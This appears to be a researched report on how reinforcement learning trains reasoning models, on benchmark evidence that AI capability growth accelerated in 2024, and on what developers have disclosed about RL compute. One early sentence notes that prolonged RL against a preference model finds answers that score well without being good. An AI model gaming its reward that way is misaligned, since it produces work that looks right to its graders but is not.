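# Reinforcement learning compute and the rise in AI capability after 2024: how much an undisclosed input explains

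## How reasoning models are trained, and why an uncounted input matters

A reasoning model is a large language model trained by reinforcement learning (RL) to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. The first widely known one was OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, and by the following spring Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek had released their own. These companies rapidly increased the computing they used for RL, and most of them never published how much they used. At about the same time, measures of AI capability began to climb faster, although the computing that outsiders could count for the leading models was growing slowly. Developers may have been getting more capability from each unit of computing, or the count may have left out a large and growing part of what they spent on computing and on practice tasks for the models.

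### Pre-training and the older kind of post-training

Training starts with pre-training, which was for a long time by far the largest stage. The developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. After every batch, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the right token a little more probable. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published more about its methods than most of its competitors. Its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that it pre-trained its V3 model, which has 671 billion weights, on 14.8 trillion tokens. Analysts measure the computation used in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. "Training compute" means the operations in the final training run of a released model, including post-training. "R&D compute"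 is the wider total, which also includes experiments, failed runs and unreleased models.

A pre-trained model continues text plausibly but makes a poor assistant. It may well follow a question with another question, because that happens in text on the web. Developers therefore added a post-training stage, in which they first trained the model to imitate a curated set of good answers. They then asked people to choose the best of several answers, trained a second model to predict those preferences, and used reinforcement learning to make the main model more likely to give answers that the second model scored highly.

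These post-training stages used little computing. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, puts the pre-training of GPT-3 at 3,640 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day). Imitation took 4.9 and the preference stage 60, together less than 2% of the pre-training figure. The research group Epoch AI, in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), estimates that until about September 2024 most language models received 100 times as much computing in pre-training as in post-training. Leaving out post-training therefore made an estimate of total training compute only a percent or two too low, which hardly matters for a quantity that multiplies from year to year.

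### One step of reinforcement learning

A model that predicts human preferences only approximates them, and prolonged reinforcement learning tends to find answers that score well with it but aren't good. For this reason, the DeepSeek team did not use such models for reasoning tasks and relied instead on verifiable rewards, which are scores that a program can compute, for instance by comparing a final answer with the known one or by running code written by the model being trained against tests. The phrase "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a published training recipe in which a checking function replaces the preference model. A rollout is one complete attempt by the model at one task. An RL environment consists of the task, the software setting for the attempt and the grader.

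Take a single maths problem: find the sum of the first 100 odd numbers. The reference answer is 10,000. In DeepSeek's procedure the model attempts the problem 16 times, with some randomness in the choice of each token so that the attempts differ. A program reads the final answer of each rollout and awards 1 if it matches the reference and 0 if it does not. (DeepSeek also rewarded correct formatting, which does not change the logic.)

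Suppose that 4 of the 16 rollouts are right, so the group's average score is 0.25. The algorithm computes an "advantage" for each rollout by subtracting the group's average from the rollout's score and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores, here 0.43. A correct rollout gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about 1.7. A wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about −0.6. The algorithm then changes the weights to make the tokens of the correct rollouts more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable, by an amount that depends on the advantage. A cap on the effect of any one update and a penalty for drifting far from an earlier copy of the model keep the change small. The updated model then attempts the next problems.

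Because each rollout is compared with its group, rare successes count most. If only one rollout in 16 is right, its advantage is nearly 4; if 15 are right, each of them gets about 0.26. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, call such a group degenerate, because it uses its full share of compute and the model learns nothing from it. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time, and harder ones as it improves. This is one reason to treat task data as a separate input.

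DeepSeek trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, in this way after pre-training, with no imitation stage in between. Each step used 16 rollouts on each of 32 problems, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This stage included no worked solutions, although the pre-training data certainly contained many. The DeepSeek team thinks that the pre-trained model could already generate plausible candidate solutions, and that reinforcement learning picked out and strengthened the good ones.

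### Where the computing goes

In pre-training, the text already exists, and the model can process all the tokens of a passage at once. In a rollout, it has to produce them one after another. *SortedRL* (2026), a paper on scheduling rollouts, explains that the chip must keep fetching the model's weights from memory during this process, so the speed of the memory limits generation more than the speed of the arithmetic does. The developer also has to keep generating new rollouts, because after each update the old ones come from an earlier version of the model. Some systems tolerate a short lag, but even they soon need fresh rollouts.

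Generating text therefore takes up most of the time in many RL runs. *SortedRL* reports that when answers may run to 16,000 tokens, generation typically uses 70% of computing resources, and a single round of rollouts from a model with 32 billion weights takes 15 to 20 minutes. In earlier measurements compiled by Gholipour and colleagues, generation took from about 70% to over 90% of the time in a training step. Their own measurements were lower, at 49% for fairly short answers and 58% for longer chains of thought. Some of the time is spent waiting, because in the simplest arrangement the update cannot begin until the slowest rollout has finished.

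However, a share of time is not the same as a share of arithmetic. A chip waiting for data from memory costs as much per hour as a busy one but performs fewer operations. Measuring RL in FLOP can therefore make it look smaller relative to pre-training than measuring it in chip-hours or dollars would.

Compute also rises with the length of the chain of thought. A step with 512 rollouts generates about half a million tokens if each rollout is 1,000 tokens long, and about five million if each is 10,000. Rollouts tend to get longer during training. R1-Zero's answers grew steadily although DeepSeek did not reward length, and after step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536. Researchers with less compute limit the length instead. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) allowed 12,288 tokens of thinking in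 most of its experiments, to get results faster, and cut off any rollout that ran over.

Long chains of thought cost money during use as well as during training. Inference compute is the computing a finished model uses to answer, and a model that writes ten times as many tokens before its answer needs roughly ten times as much of it, or somewhat more. The developer pays for the training run once, but inference costs money for every question, including those in a benchmark test. A reasoning model's higher score therefore reflects extra spending on both training and inference.

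### Returns, residuals and a farm's missing fertiliser

Economists have long dealt with the residual, the growth that remains after subtracting the contribution of the counted inputs. A farm might harvest 100 tonnes of wheat in one year and 130 tonnes some years later, from the same fields and with the same hours of work. The returns to inputs, meaning the gain in output for a given proportional increase in inputs, appear to have risen. The counted inputs have not grown, so the residual is the whole 30%, and an accountant would probably attribute it to better farming.

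Now suppose the farmer had also doubled the fertiliser without recording it, and that doubling it on this land raises the harvest by 20%. Fertiliser then explains the rise from 100 tonnes to 120. Better farming explains only the rise from 120 to 130, or about 8%, which is a much smaller gain in productivity than one would infer from the books.

Whether a residual remains after inputs are measured better varies from case to case. Jorgenson and Griliches (1967), in *The Explanation of Productivity Change*, concluded that increases in labour and capital accounted for almost all of the postwar growth of the US economy, leaving very little for improved technique. The economist Edward Denison disputed this, and most later work concluded that measurement errors matter but don't explain the whole residual. In American farming, the residual remained. The USDA Economic Research Service counts fertiliser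 as an input and adjusts for changes in input quality, but still finds that farm output grew by 1.46% a year between 1948 and 2021 while total input fell slightly, so productivity accounts for all of the growth.

AI researchers calculate residuals in much the same way. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses families of models with a common training recipe to estimate how much capability extra training FLOP adds, and attributes the remaining growth to algorithmic progress. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), an experiment on how quickly people finish office tasks with AI help, splits a total effect of 0.083 (on the logarithm of the time taken) into 0.048 from larger training compute and a residual of 0.035, which it compares to the residual in growth economics. The method is reasonable, but it depends on complete compute figures. If they leave out RL compute, its effect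 ends up in the residual and looks like algorithmic progress.

### The puzzle and its possible answers

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. The index combines results on many benchmarks into a single scale. Recorded inputs did not keep pace. Epoch AI estimates that most of the models that set new records in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, which is growth of at most about 1.6 times a year. Compute for the largest training runs grew faster, on a trend of five times a year that would come to more than fiftyfold over the same period, but the models with the most training compute were often not the best. GPT-5, for example, outperformed its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, on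 many useful tasks such as coding, though it probably used less training compute. Epoch AI acknowledges that the exact numbers are uncertain.

One hypothesis is that reinforcement learning (RL) is the uncounted input that helps explain the rise in AI capability after 2024. Developers have said little about how much compute they use for it, according to a 2025 Epoch AI review of the public evidence, although OpenAI indicated a tenfold increase between o1 and its successor, o3. Even a perfect count of training FLOP would leave out the work of preparing task data. For R1, DeepSeek assembled 26,000 maths questions and 17,000 programming-contest problems. It generated and filtered test cases for contest problems whose original test cases were not public, and left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to grade.

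This explanation has three main rivals. Developers may have found better algorithms or chosen better data, and so got more out of the same inputs. Reasoning models may score well largely because they use extra inference compute at test time. Or the benchmarks may overstate the models' ability, since measured progress sped up mostly in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check and RL works best. Timing does not help much in choosing between these explanations, because heavier RL, greater inference compute and long written reasoning all arrived within the same few months, as Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) points out.

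The missing-input hypothesis also has an arithmetic problem. Suppose pre-training uses 100 units of compute and post-training uses 1. A tenfold increase in post-training raises the total from 101 to 110, or 9%, which is too little to explain much. A second tenfold increase is needed to roughly double the total. For the early reasoning models, then, the hypothesis works only if each operation spent on RL improved the model far more than one spent on pre-training. Epoch AI believes this was so, and that tripling the small amount of post-training compute did at least as much good as tripling the large amount of pre-training compute. But a defender of better technique can answer that getting so much from so little compute is itself an advance in technique. The objection weakens as RL compute approaches pre-training compute, so the case for the hypothesis depends heavily on how large the RL runs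 were and when they reached that size.

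## Benchmark records: did capability growth speed up in 2024?

The missing-input hypothesis matters only if capability began to grow faster. Several analyses of benchmark scores find that the rate of growth roughly doubled at some point in 2024. They agree less on the date. One prominent estimate puts the change five months before the first reasoning model came out, which is a problem for any explanation that relies on RL.

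### What a point on the index means

A single benchmark is a poor ruler for long-run progress. Early models all score close to zero on a hard test and later ones all score close to 100% on an easy test, so neither test can tell them apart. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this because the useful ranges of its many tests overlap. Epoch AI's *Methodology* page for the index gives the formula, which comes from educational testing, where students may have sat different exams:

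expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that determines how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all these values together using only a large table of known scores, so release dates and training compute cannot influence the result. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included.

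The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. How much a point adds to a test score depends on the test. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, are about equally difficult on this scale. But going from 145 to 150 should raise a model's score from 49% to 59% on WeirdML and from 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

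A second measure is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to the models. A model's time horizon is the time people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ* on the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the index was launched. At that rate, a gain of 6 points a year is a little more than one doubling a year, and 14 points is nearly three.

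Both measures depend on a choice of scale, which affects whether progress looks steady. Epoch AI assumes the formula above, and analysts usually plot the logarithm of METR's times. A different scale could keep the models in the same order but turn a straight line into a curve. A smooth change of scale can't turn a straight line into one with a sharp corner, but a corner is hard to distinguish from a curve with a few noisy data points.

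### A bend in April 2024

Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI looked for a change in the growth rate of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). From 149 models released over four years, it kept the 17 that had the highest score to date when they came out. It then fitted two straight lines that had to meet, and tried 5,000 possible dates for the meeting point. The lines fitted best when they met on 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, which is 1.85 times as steep.

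Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI penalised the extra parameters. Two lines still scored better, with a Bayes factor of 5.7. They also scored better in 80% to 90% of randomly resampled versions of the data, depending on the penalty. The 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times. However, Epoch AI did not compare the two lines with a smooth exponential curve.

This is decent evidence that the pace changed, but it rests on only 17 points. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used an earlier version of the index and found a break in the same month, with the slope increasing by a factor of 1.95. When the paper's method was applied to simulated data in which progress never sped up, it still detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, and in up to 54% under some conditions. The threshold for detecting an acceleration was a doubling of the slope, which the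 real data narrowly missed.

Growth in the time horizon also sped up. Epoch AI estimates that it became 40% faster in October 2024, and METR's own figures suggest a larger change. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. These figures depend on the choice of tasks. METR had just enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, and with the old set the figure since 2024 was 109 days. The new tasks made the trend steeper by lowering the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. For 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, METR had estimated the time a human would need instead of measuring it.

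The time horizon is not an independent check either. *A Rosetta Stone* found that a model's position on the index predicts the logarithm of its time horizon with an R² of 0.85. An error that inflated recent models' scores on programming tasks would probably affect both measures.

### Four measures and eight curves

In April 2026 Epoch AI ran a stricter test, in which curves had to predict data that had not been used to fit them. The test covered four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, and two that Epoch AI built itself, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from the second version of WeirdML.

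It fitted eight candidate curves to each measure. The simplest was a single straight line. Another was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, that did not have to meet. A third was a straight line that could bend once. The other five were smooth curves that turn upwards at different rates, from one that barely accelerates to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

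For the ECI, Epoch AI first fitted every curve to the scores up to June 2024 and measured how far each one missed the scores of the next six months. It then repeated this through the rest of the data, adding one observation at a time, and selected the curve with the smallest average error. Epoch AI repeated the test with four ways of preparing the data, such as using only record-setting models or using all the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It also checked whether dropping a single observation, or a short stretch of data, changed which curve was selected.

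Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best.

Several of the accelerating curves also did well on each measure, so the study gives stronger evidence that progress sped up than of how much it sped up. The best-performing curve also had an advantage because it used a label for each model as well as its date. Nobody could have drawn the line for reasoning models in mid-2024, because none existed yet.

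### Why the estimates differ

The figures of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for others come from another Epoch AI analysis, dated September 2026. It counts every model up to GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as non-reasoning, with seven exceptions such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and every later model as reasoning. Each group's trend line runs through the models that set a record within that group.

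The earlier figures were 8 and 15, and they differ from the later ones mostly because of method. The earlier analysis starts in December 2021, the later one with GPT-4 in March 2023. In the earlier data, the best score rose by about 22 points in the 15 months before GPT-4's release and then by less than one point in the following 11 months. Starting before that climb makes the "before" line steeper. The earlier analysis also required its two lines to meet, so a sudden jump could only appear as extra slope, which makes the "after" line steeper too. The later analysis has a gap between its lines. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the reasoning line is at 137.3 and the other at about 132.6, a difference equal to nearly nine months of progress at the old pace.

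Scores also rose quickly before GPT-4, by about 17 points a year, which is faster than the trend since. This casts doubt on the idea that progress was slow and steady until 2024. The scores from that time are very uncertain (the 90% interval for DeepMind's Gopher, where the climb starts, runs from 82 to 110), but if they are roughly right, the speed-up in 2024 was partly a recovery from one slow year. The two fast periods differ in their recorded inputs. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used nearly 70 times the training compute of GPT-3, its 2020 predecessor, but no comparable increase accompanied the gains after 2024.

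### The trouble with the date

If capability growth sped up in April 2024, RL-trained reasoning did not start the acceleration, because OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini five months later. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro all set records on the steeper part of the fitted line, and none of them is a reasoning model. On this reading, better data or some other improvement started the acceleration, and reasoning models at most kept it going.

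The fitted break date is imprecise, with a 90% interval that runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024. But the interval ends more than three weeks before the release of o1-preview, so imprecision alone doesn't reconcile the break date with the RL explanation.

A better reply is that the method would put the break too early. Suppose that non-reasoning models improve at a steady pace, and that reasoning models appear in September 2024 at a higher level and with a steeper trend. Two lines that have to meet can't reproduce that jump. They fit best if the bend comes some months early, so that the steeper line is already near the higher level by September. In Epoch AI's later analysis, the line for reasoning models, extended backwards, crosses the line for non-reasoning models in about February 2024, which indicates how early the fitted break could fall. A jump in September could therefore have produced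 a fitted break in April even if nothing changed that spring.

A wrong date in the data probably made this worse. The earlier dataset lists Gemini 1.5 Pro with a score of 132 and a release date in May 2024. The later dataset lists the May version at 127 and a separate September version at 133. The score of 132 seems to belong to the September version, and a score that is too high just after the bend makes the fitted date earlier. The October date for the time horizon fits the RL explanation better, although that estimate is also based on few models.

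Non-reasoning models improved by an average of 6 points a year, but very unevenly. In the September 2026 data, the best score in this group barely moved for almost a year, from 126.2 for GPT-4 to 126.5 for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Over the next twelve months it rose 11 points, to 137.6 for GPT-4.5, which is much closer to the pace of reasoning models than to the 6-point average. GPT-4.5 was an unusually large model, but without it the pace was still about 10 points a year. If GPT-4's true score was lower, as its wide interval allows, there was more progress in the first year than these scores show, but the second year was just as fast. Something other than long chains of thought seems to have helped in 2024.

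RL could still explain gains in models that answer without long reasoning, because developers can train these models with verifiable rewards too, as the published Tulu 3 recipe did in 2024. If the leading companies did a lot of this before September 2024, RL could account for gains in both these models and reasoning models. The benchmark record can't confirm this, because nobody outside the companies knows when they increased this kind of training or by how much. An explanation in which everything starts with o1 is therefore probably incomplete. A broader explanation that includes earlier RL fits the dates but is much harder to test.

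### Mathematics, programming and an exception

The measures that show faster growth cover similar fields. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, and one of Epoch AI's indices covers only mathematics. *A Rosetta Stone* acknowledges that its benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. These fields suit verifiable rewards, and Epoch AI notes that developers have deliberately targeted them. Capability growth in other fields may have sped up less, or not at all.

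Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, but they can't show which field has improved faster over several years. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* page explains that they are all scaled to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. They can still show a sudden jump in one field.

WeirdML is therefore a valuable exception. In one task described on the *WeirdML* site, a model has to write a program that learns from 1,000 examples to recognise shapes, such as stars and triangles, from scattered points, many of which are noise. The program must run within 120 seconds on a modest graphics chip. The model may submit five versions, sees the accuracy and any error messages after each of the first four, and is scored on its best result. The benchmark has 17 such tasks.

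To explain why progress here did not speed up, Epoch AI suggests that recent RL training has not focused on tasks that allow so few attempts and no outside tools. It adds that the data covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

WeirdML is a programming benchmark graded by a program, so progress on it should have sped up too if verifiable answers were enough to produce faster progress. It didn't, which fits better with the view that models improve mainly on the kinds of task they practise. If that view is right, the range of training tasks a developer buys or builds is a separate input that more compute can't simply replace.

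The restrictions may also hide some of the models' ability. *Agentic WeirdML* gave two models from 2026 the same tasks but let them explore the data and test their code before submitting it. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 11.5 percentage points, to 87.9%, while GPT-5.5 gained only about 3, to 88.3%. There are no such results for older models, so it isn't known whether the trend would have bent in 2024 if all models had been allowed tools.

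More recent tests point to a weakness in tasks that need judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's latest results. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee, including the two at the top of the ECI. But these results are from a single moment, so models could still have improved at such tasks faster since 2024 than before.

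This selection counts both for and against the missing-input hypothesis. If the speed-up is confined to mathematics and programming, there is less extra growth to explain than the ECI suggests. But that growth is then concentrated where developers applied most of their RL, whereas general improvements in pre-training would be expected to show up more evenly.

### What a change of pace can reveal about causes

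The date of a break can rule out causes that came later, but it can't separate causes that arrived together, as the main candidates did here. The shape of the change helps a little more. A single new technique or increase in answer length should raise scores once and leave the slope of the later trend unchanged. A trend that stays steeper for two years needs a cause that keeps operating, such as RL or inference compute that multiplies every few months, or a faster stream of new techniques. A fast-growing uncounted input could therefore explain the steeper slope, while a new technique or longer answers could explain the jump.

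Inside information does not necessarily settle the matter. METR had extensive access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded that capability growth had roughly doubled again since October 2025, and that most of this was probably due to AI doing AI research. But METR says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

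A steeper trend also doesn't necessarily mean higher returns, because the ECI trends measure capability gained per year, regardless of how much inputs grew. In Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis, the reasoning line is about 2.2 times as steep as the other. Suppose that total inputs tripled every year before reasoning models arrived, that capability rises with the logarithm of those inputs, and that technique played no part. For returns to have stayed the same, total inputs would then have had to start growing about elevenfold a year.

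## What developers have disclosed about RL compute

Whether total inputs grew that fast depends largely on the size of the RL runs, but the companies with the strongest models have published almost no absolute figures for RL compute. OpenAI and xAI have only compared one model's RL compute with another's, or with pre-training compute. The few absolute figures come from developers that release their models' weights, especially DeepSeek.

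### OpenAI's tenfold increase

The best-known disclosure is a chart that OpenAI showed in the livestream launching o3 in April 2025. It plots accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition against training compute, on a logarithmic scale. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, reads the chart as showing versions of o1 across a thousandfold range of compute, o3 extending that range by another factor of ten, and accuracy rising from about 26% to 88%. The chart doesn't give absolute amounts of compute, and the presenters didn't add any detail aloud.

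OpenAI did not specify whether the chart's horizontal axis showed total training compute or only RL compute. Epoch AI gives two reasons for thinking it was only RL. First, the earliest version of o1 on the chart had a ten-thousandth of o3's compute but solved about a quarter of the problems. A model with that little total training would have solved hardly any. Second, if the axis showed total compute, OpenAI would have had to build many versions of o1 from badly incomplete pre-training, which makes little sense.

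A third reason is that, according to *RL Environments and RL for Science* by the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1 and o3 on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o. If so, both totals include the same pre-training compute, and a tenfold rise in the total would require an RL stage that used at least nine times as much compute as all of pre-training, which is very hard to believe for early 2025.

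OpenAI's written announcement supports the tenfold figure from the chart. Under a heading about scaling reinforcement learning, OpenAI (2025) reported an additional order of magnitude "in both training compute and inference-time reasoning". This also confirms that inference compute rose along with RL compute. Maginative's *OpenAI Launches o3 and o4-mini* and Khatri et al. both put the increase at more than ten times, but they appear to be repeating OpenAI's figure rather than providing independent evidence.

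OpenAI gave a multiple without a starting point, so readers can infer very little about how much compute it used for RL. A tenfold increase from a very small RL stage would barely change total compute. But if o1's RL stage already used 10% as much compute as its pre-training, o3's RL stage would match pre-training, and the total would rise by about 80%. OpenAI's statement is consistent with both cases. It is also unclear what OpenAI counts as training compute for a reasoning model.

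### Grok 4 and RL at the scale of pre-training

xAI went further in July 2025, because it compared RL with pre-training. A chart in its launch video for Grok 4, which Ord reproduces, shows pre-training compute in white and RL compute in orange, and for Grok 4 the two are about equal. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes RL "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs (the graphics chips used for AI), with more than ten times the compute used before. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports that the comparison was with Grok 3.

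If both models had the same amount of pre-training, Grok 3's RL stage used about 10% as much compute as pre-training, and total training compute rose 1.8 times, from 1.1 to 2 times the pre-training compute. Counting only pre-training would have shown no increase, which makes this the clearest case in which leaving out RL would distort the count.

xAI gave no absolute numbers and did not say whether the bars measure operations or chip time, which can differ widely for RL. If the bars show chip time and RL ran at a fifth of the speed of pre-training, Grok 4's RL stage used 20% as many operations as its pre-training. Total operations would then have risen by about 18%.

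xAI also reports that new infrastructure and algorithms made its training six times as compute-efficient, and that it expanded its checkable training data from mainly mathematics and code to many more fields. Grok 4 therefore combined more compute with better technique and more task data, and its scores don't show how much each contributed.

### Amodei's dollar figures

In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave rare dollar figures for RL spending in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that spending on the RL stage was still small "for all players" and that going from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. He added that companies were working quickly to raise this spending to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

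Pre-training DeepSeek-V3 took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and cost roughly $6 million. At that price, $1 million buys about 5 × 10²³ FLOP and $200 million buys about 10²⁶, close to the scale of the largest training runs of the time. Amodei also wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's strongest released model at that point, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. A $1 million RL stage would add only a few percent to that cost, while an RL stage in the hundreds of millions would cost several times as much as the training Amodei described.

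The essay is good evidence about early 2025, at least for Anthropic, whose accounts Amodei could see. He was presumably guessing about other companies, and Epoch AI notes that the two dollar figures may not describe any particular model. Amodei also argued in the essay that R1 was no great breakthrough, and a low cost for its RL stage supports that argument. The hundreds of millions were planned spending, and the essay does not show when any company reached that level.

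### DeepSeek's GPU-hours

DeepSeek had not published a cost for R1 when Epoch AI made its first estimate in January 2025, but a later version of *DeepSeek-R1* includes a cost table. Training the experimental R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips, or 101,000 GPU-hours. Creating data for imitation training took another 5,000, and training R1 itself took 41,000. The total of 147,000 GPU-hours would cost $294,000 at a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, which is between Amodei's two figures.

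The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.664 million GPU-hours on the same kind of chip for pre-training the underlying model. Khatri and colleagues divide a rounded 100,000 hours for R1-Zero by this number and get 3.75%. The share is 5.5% with all three items in the table and 1.5% with only the last. The 1.5% figure is too low because DeepSeek used cleaned-up R1-Zero outputs to prepare the pre-trained model for R1's own RL training. None of these shares includes DeepSeek's preparatory experiments on a smaller model with 30 billion weights.

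### How an outside estimate went wrong

Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* estimated that the RL cost about $1 million, or nearly 20% of the cost of pre-training. The calculation started with 8,000 training steps, each with 64 attempts at 1,024 problems, for a total of 524 million rollouts. At an average of 4,000 tokens each, the rollouts came to about 2.1 trillion tokens. V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token, and Epoch AI allowed 8 operations per active weight for generating the token and learning from it. The total is about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, compared with about 3 × 10²⁴ for pre-training.

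Epoch AI took the numbers of problems and attempts from DeepSeek's earlier work and called them the largest source of uncertainty. It suggested its estimate might be too high by a factor of two. The settings DeepSeek later published imply about 5.3 million rollouts, roughly a hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate.

Yet the estimated cost was only about five times too high, because a second error offset most of the first. Epoch AI assumed that RL would use the chips as efficiently as pre-training, at about 23% of their peak speed. With DeepSeek's number of rollouts and the same average length, Epoch AI's formula gives about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.2% of pre-training compute. Over 101,000 GPU-hours, that is about 1% of peak speed, and Epoch AI had considered even 5% unrealistically low. The compute and speed figures are probably somewhat too low because rollouts became longer late in the run, but correcting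 for this would still leave them far below Epoch AI's assumptions.

Much of the lost speed may be due to chips waiting for the longest rollouts to finish. DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time, in about 650 rounds, and limited each rollout to 32,768 tokens, later 65,536. If at least one rollout in every round reached the limit, at the 50 tokens a second that Epoch AI gives for R1 in ordinary use, generation would have taken about 140 of the 198 hours, with many chips nearly idle towards the end of each round.

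R1-Zero's RL stage was thus 3.8% of pre-training in chip time and probably well under 1% in operations. Anyone estimating RL compute needs to say which of the two they are measuring, and chip time is more trustworthy here because DeepSeek reported it directly. This case also shows that one unpublished setting can make a FLOP estimate wrong by a factor of 100, even when the resulting cost looks reasonable.

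The correction to R1's figure also weakens an argument about OpenAI's models. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that the RL stages of o1 and o3 were probably not many orders of magnitude smaller than the largest training runs, partly on the grounds that two published models had exceeded 10²³ FLOP. One of those models was R1, which falls well short of that level when its compute is calculated with DeepSeek's own settings.

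### Two small RL stages

The other model in that argument was Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, whose RL stage for reasoning took 140,000 hours on H100 chips. Epoch AI converts these hours into operations as follows:

140,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ operations a second × 0.30 ≈ 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP

Here 10¹⁵ is roughly the chip's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, and 0.30 is the assumed share of that speed the run achieved. Nvidia developed the model from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to pre-train, so the RL stage used about 0.4% as much compute as pre-training. Nvidia reported the hours, but the 30% is based on experience with pre-training. If Nvidia's chips had run as slowly as DeepSeek's seem to have, the RL stage would have used only about 10²² FLOP in the same hours. Nvidia's system was different, and the true figure could be anywhere between the two estimates.

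For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, Epoch AI counts tokens instead. The RL stage had 90 steps, each with 64 problems and 8 attempts per problem:

90 × 64 × 8 = 46,080 rollouts

46,080 × 10,000 tokens ≈ 460 million tokens

460 million tokens × 14 billion weights × 6 operations ≈ 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

The factor of 6 is a standard approximation for the number of operations per weight that a model needs to learn from one token. The length of 10,000 tokens is the least certain input, because Epoch AI took it from the visual midpoint of a graph. Doubling it would still leave the total below 10²⁰ FLOP. The uncertainty hardly matters here, since the RL stage used less than 0.01% as much compute as pre-training on any plausible assumption. R1-Zero had more than 100 times as many rollouts.

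### Borrowed reasoning traces

Both models nevertheless score well on benchmarks, and Llama-Nemotron Ultra's results are comparable to those of R1 and o1. Before the RL stage, Nvidia trained its model to imitate reasoning traces (written-out chains of thought) from DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft used data from OpenAI's o3-mini. Much of the trial and error had already taken place in other companies' training runs, so these results don't show that strong reasoning needs almost no RL.

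Learning a known method takes much less compute by imitation than by RL. In RL, a model receives one score for a rollout of perhaps thousands of tokens, whereas a reasoning trace gives it the right next token at every position. Ord estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as next-token prediction. Imitation also makes later RL more productive, because the model starts with fewer problems on which every attempt fails.

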